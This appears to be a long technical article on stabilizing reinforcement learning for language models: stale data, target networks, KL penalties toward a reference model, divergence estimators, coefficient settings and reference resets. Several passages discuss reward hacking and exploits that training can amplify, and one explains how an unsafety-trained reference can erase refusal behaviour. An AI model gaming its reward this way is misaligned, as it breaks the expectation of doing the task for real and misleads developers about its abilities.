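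In their delayed-data experiments, Hilton and colleagues found a different fault in each of the two simpler schemes. Using the recent policy for both purposes made the statistical correction wrong, and training became highly unstable after even a small delay. Using the outdated copy for both made learning slower than necessary with slightly old data, though the extra restraint of staying near the policy that generated the data helped with very old data.

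They then replaced the snapshot with an exponential moving average of the policy's weights. They wanted a reference of constant age, and an average approximates one without keeping every intermediate copy in memory. Their default decay rate of 0.889 gives an average age of 8 updates, much lower than that of the averaged reference models with ages in the hundreds.

An average of fixed age also solves a problem with small batches. PPO renews its snapshot once per round, so if each round contains less data, the snapshot is younger and restrains the policy less. To divide the batch size by 4 without changing how training behaves, Hilton and colleagues multiply the average's age by 4, from 8 updates to 32, and halve the step size of the Adam optimizer. They tested this rule using Phasic Policy Gradient, a relative of PPO, with the number of parallel copies of each game ranging from 256 down to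 1. Final normalized scores with 256 copies and with 1 differed by 0.052, or by 0.019 excluding the game Heist, whose behaviour they could not explain.

Correcting the step size made the largest difference. Correcting the average's age made only a small difference at each batch size, perhaps partly because Phasic Policy Gradient is fairly insensitive to the strength of its KL penalty. With the batch size unchanged, the averaged snapshot beat the ordinary one on all eight games not used for tuning, but the gains were small, and evaluating the averaged network increased PPO's computation by 30%.

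### Stale data in language-model training

Language models made this separation useful because their responses vary so much in length. If training waits for every response in a batch, processors sit idle until the longest one finishes. Asynchronous systems keep generating while the policy trains, so some responses come from policy versions several updates old. *Relax* (2026) credits AReaL, an asynchronous system from 2025, with making training up to 2.77 times as fast. AReaL uses the separated objective, and its snapshot is the policy just before each training step.

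Systems also limit how old the data may be. *DORA* (2026) requires the current policy to be at most K versions ahead of the version that wrote a response. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) reports that raising such a limit slowed early training. It attributes staleness to policy updates made while a long response is still being written and to the time finished responses wait in a queue. A developer can shorten the queue, but the policy will still change while long responses are being written.

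Some systems load new weights into the generating software partway through a response. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) observes that different parts of the response then come from different versions of the policy, so the training program can't recover a single sampling copy to correct for. The separated objective assumes that such a copy exists.

Long responses make the correction difficult. An exact correction at the thousandth token has to multiply the ratios of all thousand tokens, and if each ratio is 1.01, the product is about 21,000. *Reusing Rollouts under Policy Lag* (2026) replaces that product with a geometric mean, which in this case would be 1.01. The researchers trained a model on mathematics and made either one pass or four passes over each batch of responses. After 2,400 updates, four passes with this correction gave about the same average accuracy as one pass (49.66%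 compared with 49.56%) from a quarter as many batches (150 compared with 600).

Some recent methods don't keep the two copies separate. The clipped objective in *COPC* (2026) measures the ratio directly against the stale sampling copy, as ordinary PPO would. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) penalizes divergence from the sampling copy. This lets training fit the log-ratio by regression, so the update needs neither a clip nor a correction factor. In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) use no probabilities from the sampling copy. They found that when the current policy evaluates stale responses, the good and bad ones can carry losses of different sizes, so they rescale each response's loss to restore the balance.

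### Target networks in Q-learning

Q-learning needs a lagged copy for another reason: the network supplies its own training targets. A Q-network estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After an action brings reward r and leads to a new situation s′, training moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s′. The network's own estimate appears in this target, so a change to the network changes what it is trying to match. Course slides from Virginia Tech warn that simple Q-learning with neural networks oscillates or diverges.

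For example, suppose one situation leads to another, and a single weight, w, sets their estimated values at w and 2w. There is no reward, so both true values are zero. Let γ be 0.99, and suppose training adjusts w only to move the first estimate towards its target, which is 0.99 · 2w, or 1.98w. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update multiplies w by 1.098. Raising the first estimate also raises its target, so w keeps growing, and after 100 updates it is about 11,500 times its initial value.

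A target network is an older copy of the network that supplies the second situation's value. Freezing it for those 100 updates keeps the target fixed, and w settles at 1.98 times its starting value. After the copy is next replaced, w nearly doubles again, so the lag slows the divergence but does not stop it. The delay gives other data time to correct the error. In this example, observations showing that the second situation is worthless would pull w back down.

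*Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) describes DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games from the screen image. DQN uses a target network, which is replaced every 10,000 updates, and experience replay, which stores past moves and trains on random samples of them. To measure how much each contributed, Mnih and colleagues trained versions with and without it for 10 million frames on five games and reported the best evaluation score.

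| Game | Replay and target network | Replay only | Target network only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 317 | 241 | 10 | 3 |
| Enduro | 1,006 | 831 | 142 | 29 |
| River Raid | 7,447 | 4,103 | 2,868 | 1,453 |
| Seaquest | 2,894 | 823 | 1,003 | 276 |
| Space Invaders | 1,089 | 826 | 373 | 302 |

With replay on, removing the target network lowered the score by 17% to 72%, depending on the game. Removing replay lowered it more in every game except Seaquest. The comparison may understate how much the target network helps stability, because a run that later collapsed was still scored at its peak.

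### How a penalty towards the previous policy averages out errors

Replacing an anchor repeatedly also has a statistical benefit. Vieillard, Kozuno and colleagues (2020), in *Leverage the Average*, studied algorithms that estimate Q-values, improve the policy, and repeat, with a KL penalty towards the policy of the previous round. If τ is the penalty coefficient and Q_j the estimate in round j, the optimal policies follow the same pattern as reference resets:

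π_{k+1} ∝ π_k · exp(Q_k/τ) ∝ π₀ · exp((Q₀ + Q₁ + … + Q_k)/τ).

The policy depends on the sum of all estimates so far. Without the penalty, it would choose the action with the highest value in the latest estimate, whatever error that estimate contained.

Suppose one action is better than another by 0.1, and each round's estimate of the difference has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. A policy based on the latest estimate alone favors the wrong action 42% of the time. Averaging the estimates over 100 rounds reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.05, and a policy based on that average favors the wrong action about 2% of the time. As with reference resets, averaging would not remove a consistent error.

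Vieillard and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one. The bound depends on the average of the errors, whereas errors accumulate in earlier bounds. It also grows in proportion to the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), rather than to its square. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 and its square is 10,000.

The theory requires each new policy to match the formula exactly, but a neural network may be unable to represent that policy, as *Generalized Munchausen Reinforcement Learning using Tsallis KL Divergence* (2023) explains. Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist avoided this problem in *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by adding α · τ · ln π(a|s) to the reward, where π is the current policy and α is between 0 and 1. The logarithm is never positive, so the added term lowers the reward for actions the policy is unlikely to choose.

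This extra reward acts as a KL penalty even though the algorithm never computes one. The next policy is proportional to exp(Q/τ), and Q now includes α · τ · ln π_k. Dividing by τ and taking the exponential turns that term into a power of the previous policy:

π_{k+1} ∝ π_k^α · exp((rest of Q)/τ).

At α = 1, this is the full penalty for moving away from the previous policy. *q-Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a smaller α splits τ between a KL penalty and a bonus for keeping the policy random. Older estimates then lose weight each round. At α = 0.9, an estimate from ten rounds ago has 35% of the weight of the newest. The initial policy's influence shrinks at the same rate, because its exponent is multiplied by α every round.

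PPO's snapshot is the initial model only in the first round, and small changes can add up over later rounds. Even if no round raised a token's probability by more than 20%, a token that started at 0.1% could pass 50% after 35 rounds. Clipping, averaged snapshots, target networks and penalties towards the previous policy make training more stable or let it use older data, but none keeps the policy near the initial model.

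## Setting a penalty against the starting model

Developers add an explicit penalty to keep a policy near the initial model. They must choose which model the penalty measures distance from, where it enters the training objective, how to estimate it and how large a coefficient to give it. Two runs with the same coefficient can produce very different policies if the other choices differ.

### Choosing the reference model

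If all responses to a training prompt earn the same reward, the optimal policy for that prompt is the reference model. The reference model therefore determines how the policy behaves wherever rewards are equal.

A pretrained reference preserves general knowledge and a wide range of writing styles, but few of an assistant's habits. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that DeepSeek started R1-Zero from a pretrained model because the company suspected that human-defined reasoning patterns would limit exploration. A supervised fine-tuned reference, the usual choice in RLHF, also preserves the style and format of the answers. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, uses one to keep the model's language from degrading and its output format from drifting.

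Using an older model as the reference can undo safety training. Suppose a safety-trained model refuses 95% of certain harmful requests, while the pretrained model it came from refused 5%. A new run rewards something unrelated, so refusing and complying receive the same reward. The optimum stays at 95% refusals if the reference is the safety-trained model, but falls to 5% if it is the pretrained model. Both effects depend on harmful requests appearing among the training prompts, because the penalty is computed only on those prompts.

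Sometimes a run is meant to remove something that the penalty preserves. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to make a model unlearn information, and its reference is the model that still has the information. Suppose that model reveals a fact 90% of the time and training gives a reward of 1 for withholding it. The optimal policy still reveals the fact 55% of the time at β = 0.5, but only about 0.04% of the time at β = 0.1.

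Adding general prompts to training can protect behaviour outside the task. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes training in rounds, with the initial model as the reference throughout. In addition to being penalized, the policy is trained to imitate the initial model's answers to about 2,500 general prompts per round, which reduces the forward KL on prompts outside the task. The penalty applies only to tokens with an advantage of exactly zero, so it doesn't oppose the reward on other tokens.

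### In the reward or in the loss

In RLHF with PPO, the penalty is part of the reward. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each token's reward includes a penalty of β · ln(π/π_ref), and the reward model's score usually comes at the end of the response. DeepSeek's method, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), samples several responses to each question and compares each reward with the group's average. It instead adds the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that training reduces. *SeRL* (2025) notes that two other algorithms, REINFORCE++ and RLOO, put the penalty in the reward, as PPO does.

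*DeepSeek-R1* gives a reason for moving the penalty from the reward to the loss. Reinforcement learning maximizes the total reward over a response, so penalties on individual tokens add up, which may discourage long responses. Suppose the policy diverges from the reference by an average of 0.002 nats per token, and the penalty coefficient β is 0.05. The total penalty is then 0.1 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 1.0 for one of 10,000 tokens, which equals the reward for a correct answer. If the loss averages the penalty over tokens, as in *CatalyticMLLM*, the penalty is 0.0001 for both responses.

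The size of this effect depends on β. At DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, even a summed penalty on the longer response would be only 0.02. DeepSeek compared PPO with GRPO on mathematics problems, but the result doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. PPO did considerably worse at first, then came close to GRPO after DeepSeek changed λ, a setting in PPO's advantage estimates.

*The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) divides a response into writing an attempt, which takes many tokens, and deciding whether to stop or try again. In its account, the penalty on writing grows with the attempt's length, but the penalty on the decision does not.

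Summing and averaging differ only in scale for a response of a given length. Zhang and Ba derive a deeper difference in the gradients. Let c_n = ln(π/π_ref) for the n-th of L tokens. Averaged over responses from the policy, the gradients are

sequence-level: Σ (c_n + c_{n+1} + … + c_L) · ∇ ln π(y_n)

token-level: Σ c_n · ∇ ln π(y_n).

The sequence-level gradient weights each token by its own divergence plus that of every later token. If three tokens have divergences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the first receives a weight of 1.2 at the sequence level and 0.1 at the token level. The sequence-level form therefore heavily penalizes an opening that leads the policy into unfamiliar text, while the token-level form barely penalizes it.

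Only the sequence-level penalty has the optimum π₀ · exp(r/β)/Z. For example, if β = 0.5 and the exploit with an initial probability of 1% consists of two tokens, each with a probability of 10% under the reference, the sequence-level penalty holds it at 6.9%. With the token-level gradient, it levels off at 9.7%, above the limit of exp(1/β) times its initial probability, which is 7.4%. If the same 1% is split over four equally likely tokens, the exploit reaches 13.9% with the token-level gradient.

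Zhang and Ba nonetheless recommend the token-level penalty for reasoning models, which have long responses and reliable rewards. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a sequence-level penalty and an averaged reference, reached an average accuracy of 10.6%. GRPO with a token-level penalty reached 31.2% with a fixed reference and 34.8% with an averaged one. WARP differs from GRPO in more than its penalty, so the gap may have other causes.

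### Estimating the divergence from samples

An exact KL divergence for one token requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens. Most training programs estimate it from the sampled token alone. With w = π_ref/π for that token, the three common estimators, which John Schulman described in an online note, are

K1 = −ln w

K2 = ½ (ln w)²

K3 = w − 1 − ln w.

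Suppose the next token can be A or B. The reference gives each a probability of 0.5, and the policy gives A 0.8 and B 0.2. The table shows each estimator's value and how strongly it pulls A's log-odds towards the reference. A negative pull moves the policy further from the reference.

| Estimator | Value if A is sampled | Value if B is sampled | Average value | Average pull in the loss | Average pull in the reward |
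|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0 | 0.222 |
| K2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 | 0.222 | −0.049 |
| K3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.300 | −0.078 |
| Exact reverse KL | | | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0.222 |

K1 and K3 give the right value on average, and K3 usually varies less from sample to sample. K2's value is too low here. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains that an estimator with the right value can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the policy affects the average estimate by changing both the value for each token and how often each token appears. Differentiating the loss captures only the first effect, while a penalty in the reward captures only the second.

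K1's whole gradient comes from the frequencies, so K1 works in the reward but has no average effect in the loss. K3's gradient has two parts, 0.300 and −0.078, which add up to the correct 0.222, but neither is correct alone. K2 has the right gradient in the loss even though its value is wrong.

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) tested K1 and K3 in the reward and in the loss, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with four values of β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every value, as one might expect from a pull in the wrong direction. K1 in the loss made the Llama model unstable at three of the four values, because it adds noise even though its average effect is zero. Training was stable with K1 in the reward and with K3 in the loss.

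### What K3 in the loss actually penalizes

GRPO puts K3 in the loss, and Tang and Munos show that its average gradient there is that of the forward KL, with the reference first. (They call this direction "reverse", the opposite of the usual convention.) The optimal policy is then

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The exploit ends up far more likely under the forward KL than under the reverse KL. If the response is a single choice, β = 0.5 and the exploit's initial probability is 1%, its final probability is 6.9% under the reverse KL and 51% under the forward KL. Under the forward KL, even an exploit that starts at one in a million reaches about 50%, because the final probability of any rare exploit is close to 1 − β. Its initial probability then affects only how long training takes to find it.

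The forward KL should be better at preserving old behaviour, but estimating it from the policy's own samples weakens that advantage. If the policy's probability for B falls to 1% while the reference keeps it at 50%, K3's average pull towards B is 0.49, about 11 times that of the reverse KL. Almost all of it comes from the one sample in 100 that contains B, where the pull is 48.5. With few samples, the penalty for abandoning B is therefore usually close to zero and occasionally very large. Once the policy stops producing B, the samples can't restore it.

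The ratio w can be much larger for a whole response than for a single token. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies language models that refine a whole text instead of writing it token by token. Of the three estimators it applied to whole sequences, only K2 gave stable and effective training.

K3 differs little from the correct gradient while the policy stays near the reference, because the two directions of KL are then almost equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics at β = 0.001 and found that both gave a similar trade-off between reward and divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate one with 70 billion parameters, so that the two started far apart. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while K3 made little progress. Gradients that accounted for later tokens reduced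 the reverse KL faster than the correct gradient did. In a long run, the policy could move far enough from a fixed reference for these differences to matter.

### Corrected estimators

Several fixes restore the missing part of the gradient. Zhang and Ba multiply the estimate by the current token probability divided by a frozen copy of itself. This factor always equals 1, but its gradient accounts for the change in sampling frequencies. Applying this factor to K3 changes the pull in the example from 0.300 to 0.222. Applying it to a frozen K1 gives an estimator they call K4, which also has the right value and gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines K3's value with K2's gradient.

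All of these estimators assume that the current policy generated the response. If an older copy of the policy generated it, even K2's gradient becomes biased. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies K3 by the ratio of the current policy's probability to the older copy's, which corrects both K3's gradient and the mismatch between the data and the current policy.

Zhang and Ba estimate the KL more accurately by computing it exactly for the k most likely tokens and estimating the remainder from one extra sampled token. In their search experiment, which used an averaged reference throughout, replacing K3 with the forward version of this method raised average accuracy from 34.8% to 42.3%. The reverse version reached 36.4%, or 42.5% with an added term that moves some probability away from the most likely tokens. With k = 32, dropping the extra sample made almost no difference, at 42.2%.

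Shah and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Zhang and Ba about where the penalty belongs. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss on every test. For the Qwen model, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions, which were outside the training task. For the Llama model, the gains were 16% and 4%.

Shah and colleagues changed both the position of the penalty and the direction of KL it enforced, so their result doesn't show that a sequence-level penalty beats a token-level one with the right gradient. They also limited the responses to 1,024 tokens, while Zhang and Ba's argument is about long reasoning. K1 in the reward is a sound default for short responses, but the evidence favors a token-level penalty with a corrected estimator for long ones.

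### Setting the coefficient

Published coefficients range from 0.0001 in *Scaling Up RL* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.1 in the multi-agent training and 1 in the largest setting Shah and colleagues tried. These numbers are not directly comparable, because some developers sum the penalty over a response while others average it, and because doubling all rewards has the same effect on the optimum as halving β.

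GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a question with half its responses correct, and about 0.1 for a question with 1% correct. Dividing by a smaller number gives the reward more weight relative to the penalty, so the same β restrains the policy about five times less on the harder question.

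For a summed penalty with the correct gradient, the limit of exp(1/β) can be read as a number of draws from the starting model. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, compares training with drawing N outputs and keeping a correct one if there is any, which makes a rare success about N times as likely. At β = 0.36, training can achieve at most what 16 draws would. Neither approach can produce an output to which the starting model gives zero probability.

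A developer can set a target KL from the starting model and adjust β during training to keep the policy near it, instead of using a fixed β. Ziegler and colleagues did this in their 2019 work on GPT-2. After each update they calculated the relative error, (measured KL − target KL)/target KL, limited it to the range from −0.2 to 0.2, and multiplied β by 1 + 0.1 times the result. If the target is 6 nats and the policy is at 9, the error of 0.5 is limited to 0.2 and β rises by 2%. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates. If the policy stays well below the target, β shrinks at a similar rate until the penalty has little effect.

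A target makes runs comparable, since they end at about the same distance from the initial model even if their rewards have different scales. But the controller responds only to distance, so it raises β whether the policy is learning something useful or hacking the reward.

Another option is to lower β on a planned schedule. Ackermann and colleagues kept the reference fixed and divided β by 2 in the second stage, by 3 in the third, and so on. This clearly beat a constant β but did worse than resetting the reference, even though both methods had the same theoretical optimum at each stage.

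When β is too large, the penalty dominates the loss and the reward stops rising. The stall that led to reference resets in *Scaling Up RL* occurred even with β at 0.0001. A lower final score is another sign that β is too large. In both of Shah and colleagues' stable configurations, performance fell as β rose. But accuracy may miss some benefits of a stronger penalty. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tested three coefficients against a frozen base model. The weaker penalties gave higher accuracy on coding, but the strongest gave the highest coverage, a measure of how many problems a model can solve given several attempts.

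When β is too small, the KL can jump, scores on held-out problems can fall, and the policy can settle on a narrow set of responses. *Scaling Up RL* found that sampling at a higher temperature, which makes responses more random, only delayed this narrowing, while a KL penalty was a stronger and more stable remedy. Zhang and Ba found that training all of a model's weights needed a small positive β to avoid collapse.

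Some training problems need a different fix. Later in NVIDIA's run, responses suddenly became longer because the model repeated its answers without stopping, and the developers changed the reward to penalize that. Raising β also does not reliably make up for a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar reward hacking at every weight from 0 to 0.1.

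The logged penalty covers only training prompts, so it is not enough to judge the setting. The multi-agent study used a separate set of 170 examples to measure the forward KL from the initial model every ten steps. After training, it compared these measurements with a threshold of 0.01. A developer could also use such a threshold to stop a run.

### Whether to keep the penalty at all

Many developers leave the penalty out when a program can check the answers. DAPO, a 2025 training recipe from ByteDance, omits it because a model that learns long chains of reasoning will move far from its initial distribution anyway. The Dr. GRPO paper, which presents a revised version of GRPO, points out that a rule-based checker stays accurate as the policy changes, whereas a reward model may not. Mistral's report on Magistral judged that the penalty did not justify the computation needed to run a reference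 model. GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 and ScaleRL (a study of how reinforcement learning scales with computing power) also omit it.

In small experiments reported in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) trained models of 3 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics and found that lower penalty coefficients gave better accuracy and more stable training. Part of the instability at high coefficients came from their unusual reference model, a version of the base model altered to make its likely responses even likelier. It favored very short answers, which an ordinary reference doesn't necessarily do.

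NVIDIA responds in *Scaling Up RL* that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to runs that start from pretrained models. Its own run started from a model that could already reason coherently, so the developers had an ability to preserve. Other developers haven't always followed this distinction. DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from a pretrained model and kept a penalty, though its reference model changed during the run. Olmo 3's developers dropped the penalty for their reasoning model even though it had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

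Stale data provide a stronger reason to keep the penalty. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles, using responses that lagged 5, 10 or 20 updates behind the policy. Training was unstable without a penalty, but adding K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss, both at β = 0.005, stabilized it. Training only on fresh responses avoids this problem.

Recent model reports show no consensus. *DeepSeek-V3.2*, from December 2025, keeps the penalty and corrects its estimator. Mittal and colleagues list Cursor's 2026 coding model Composer 2, DeepSeek-R1, and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 among the large training runs that use KL regularization. But Kimi k1.5 penalizes divergence from the model at the start of each iteration, so it is not evidence for anchoring to the initial model.

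The same confusion can affect experiments. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were sparse and came only at the end. Those models were trained from scratch, so there was no initial model worth preserving, and the penalty measured divergence from the snapshot that generated the responses. The result shows that limiting each round of updates is useful, but it is not evidence about whether a fine-tuning run should stay near its starting model.

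Setting β to 0 in an objective with both anchors, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), leaves only the clip, which moves with the policy. The clip may also be very loose. In the first stage of DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning, ε was 10, so a token's probability could rise to 11 times its snapshot value before clipping took effect, and there was no lower limit.

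With one update per fresh batch, even the clip has no effect, so only the size and number of the updates limit the drift. Mittal and colleagues trained nearly this way for 500 to 1,000 steps at a low learning rate. Their results are weak evidence that a 10,000-step run would be equally safe without a penalty.

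## Replacing the reference model during training

When the penalty against a fixed reference has stalled a long run, a reference reset can let the policy keep moving.

### How a reset works

A run with reference resets follows a short loop:

1. Copy the initial model into the reference model.
2. Train the policy with a penalty for moving away from the reference.
3. When a chosen condition holds, copy the policy's weights into the reference.
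4. Clear the optimizer's stored state, or keep it.
5. Return to step 2.

A reset does not change the policy's weights, so the model gives the same answers just before and just after it. It affects only later training. The penalty starts again from zero, so the reward alone moves the policy at first.

Developers disagree about whether to clear the optimizer's state when they replace the reference model. For every weight, the Adam optimizer keeps a running average of recent gradients and another of their squares, and it uses both to set the size of the next step. Just after the replacement, these averages still include gradients from the old penalty, and clearing them removes that influence. But the first update after clearing moves almost every weight by the full learning rate, because Adam then divides a single gradient by its own size. The usual step in the middle of a run is much smaller,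 because gradients from successive batches partly cancel. A developer who clears the state can avoid a jump by restarting at a low learning rate and raising it over tens of steps.

### Choosing when to reset

Replacing the reference at fixed intervals requires no judgement during the run. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this while training a model to give shorter answers. A policy that changes too fast can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason, so a penalty for diverging from the current reference slows the change. The penalty cannot prevent the same decline from happening gradually, because each new reference includes any shortening that has already happened.

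Another option is to reset the reference only when scores on held-out problems stall or fall, so the reference stays fixed while training is working. But stalls have several causes. A reset helps if the penalty has grown large enough to cancel the reward for further improvement, but not if the training problems have become too easy. This trigger also makes the held-out problems part of the training procedure. In *Scaling Up RL*, the held-out problems included subsets of AIME 2024, Codeforces and other benchmarks that NVIDIA also used for its final evaluation, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

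A sudden rise in the KL divergence is the riskiest trigger for a reset. The policy may have started to go wrong, in which case a reset would make the damaged policy the new reference. The rise may also come from the estimator. Suppose the policy samples a token whose probability is about 22,000 times lower under the policy than under the reference. The K3 estimate for that token is about 22,000, while the K2 estimate is 50. One such token in a million adds 0.022 nats to the average K3, which would look like a spike if the usual average were a few thousandths. Before resetting, a developer can check whether K1 or K2 shows the same rise.

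Resets can also follow planned changes in the task. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains a model to reason in a new language by gradually raising the share of its reasoning that must be in that language. Late in training, when the target share is close to 100%, the method resets the reference and applies a KL penalty. Removing both together substantially reduced performance, but how much the reset itself contributed is unknown.

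### DeepSeek-R1's schedule

DeepSeek reset the reference at a fixed interval because it expected the policy to drift far over a long run. *DeepSeek-R1* describes three stretches of reinforcement learning and states the reset schedule for two of them.

| | R1-Zero | R1, first stage | R1, second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Pretrained model | Model fine-tuned on thousands of reasoning examples | Model after a further round of supervised fine-tuning |
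| Reset interval | 400 steps | 400 steps | Probably the same |
| Penalty coefficient | 0.001 | 0.001 | Probably the same |
| Clip range ε | Not stated | 10 | Probably the same |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |

The entries marked "probably" are based on DeepSeek's statement that the second stage kept most of the first stage's settings. If that stage kept the reset interval, the last reset came at step 1,600 of 1,700. By then the policy would have trained on preference-based rewards for 300 steps, so the reset would have copied any resulting reward hacking into the reference. Limiting those rewards to the last 400 steps protected against reward hacking more dependably than the penalty did.

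DeepSeek says it used a very loose clip range of 10 because a lower value can cut off the gradients of many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable. Because the clip range was so loose and the penalty coefficient so small, the first stage of R1 relied heavily on its learning rate to keep updates small. This may not be true of R1-Zero, whose clip range is unknown.

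R1-Zero's results do not isolate the effect of the resets. The model's accuracy and response length jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. The nearest resets were at steps 8,000 and 8,400, so the longer limit is the more likely cause.

### ProRL's resets

NVIDIA first used resets to fix problems in a training run. Its recipe, ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning), started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The training data contained about 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. *Scaling Up RL* divides the training into eight consecutive runs.

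| Run | Change at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None; all tasks except instruction following | Scores rose, then became unstable and fell |
| 2 | Reset, with the same settings | Scores improved further |
| 3 | Added instruction following | Responses suddenly became much longer |
| 4–5 | Penalized responses that did not end properly | Responses became somewhat shorter, and gains levelled off |
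| 6–7 | Two resets; 32 responses per problem instead of 16 | Scores improved again |
| 8 | Doubled the length limit; returned to 16 responses | Small gains in hard mathematics, larger gains elsewhere |

The change from Run 1 to Run 2 is the best evidence here that resets help. When NVIDIA extended Run 1 without a reset, scores on Codeforces fell sharply. With a reset and otherwise unchanged settings, validation scores kept rising. But this reset also cleared the optimizer's state, which could explain some or all of the recovery, and the comparison includes only one pair of runs. The resets in Runs 6 and 7 are harder to judge because NVIDIA doubled the number of responses per problem at the same time.

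Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) announced a second version, ProRL v2, in August. According to NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2*, it made resets routine, replacing the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or when the KL divergence spikes or validation scores stall, while keeping the optimizer state. It also replaced the K3 KL estimator with K2 and capped the log-ratio at 10 in either direction, so no single token can add more than 50 to the estimate.

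These intervals are longer relative to DeepSeek's when counted in updates rather than steps. A step in DeepSeek's run was one update, while a step in the first version of ProRL generated a new batch of responses and made four updates on it. If v2 did the same, it kept each reference model for 800 to 2,000 updates, compared with DeepSeek's 400.

### How much of ProRL's gain came from resets

The first version of ProRL improved on its starting model by an average of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science, 18.1% in instruction following and 54.8% in logic puzzles. Some of these figures are slightly higher elsewhere in *Scaling Up RL*. Resets may have kept the run going long enough to achieve these gains, but other changes clearly contributed.

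Part of the gain in logic puzzles came from formatting. The starting model put its answers in the wrong markup, even on easy problems, and training soon corrected this. In small separate experiments, NVIDIA tested a higher upper clip limit and dynamic sampling, which discards problems that the model always or never solves. These changes to GRPO raised AIME 2024 scores by up to 5%. A higher sampling temperature also made training more stable.

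ProRL v2 reached higher overall accuracy after 3,000 steps than the first version had after 2,000. The extra training, a different way of scaling advantages, and a length penalty that switched on and off could all have contributed. None of the published comparisons changes only the reset schedule, so its share of the improvement is unknown.

*JustRL* (He, Qu et al., 2025) shows that resets were not necessary for the gains in mathematics. It trained the same starting model for 4,380 steps with fixed settings, no KL penalty and no resets. Accuracy rose steadily, without the plateaus or collapses that usually prompt a reset. The trained model averaged 54.87% on nine mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.08% for ProRL v2, and training used about half as much compute.

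This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of resets, because He et al. trained only on mathematics and with a longer response limit, while ProRL covered five kinds of task. Still, it suggests that the penalty itself causes some stalls. A developer who can safely omit the penalty has no reference model to reset, but omitting it is less attractive when the reward is easy to exploit.

Resetting the reference model doesn't always restart progress. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *BroRL* that ProRL levelled off at about 3,000 steps even with periodic resets, and that its mathematics scores fell with further training. When they continued from the 3,000-step model with 512 responses per problem instead of 16, scores rose again. The additional responses gave the model more chances to find correct solutions, which resetting the reference could not do.

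### Updating the reference in preference training

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses, one chosen and one rejected, without a reward model and usually without generating new responses. It still needs a reference model. For each pair, DPO calculates how much more the policy favors the chosen response than the reference does:

m = ln( π(chosen) / π(rejected) ) − ln( π_ref(chosen) / π_ref(rejected) ).

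The loss is −ln σ(βm), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Its gradient pushes the two responses apart with a strength proportional to β · σ(−βm). At the start, m is 0 and σ(−βm) is 0.5. With β = 0.05, σ(−βm) falls to 0.047 by the time m reaches 60, so the pair has less than a tenth of its original influence. The loss also becomes flatter, as the factor σ(βm) · σ(−βm), which sets part of its curvature, drops from 0.25 to 0.045.

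Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, argue that this flattening can keep a model from recovering after it moves in a bad direction. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so it can fall while both become less likely. The lost probability then goes to responses outside the training data, whose quality nobody has judged. Once the loss is flat, training can do little to reverse this. Replacing the reference with the current policy returns m to 0 and restores the gradient and curvature.

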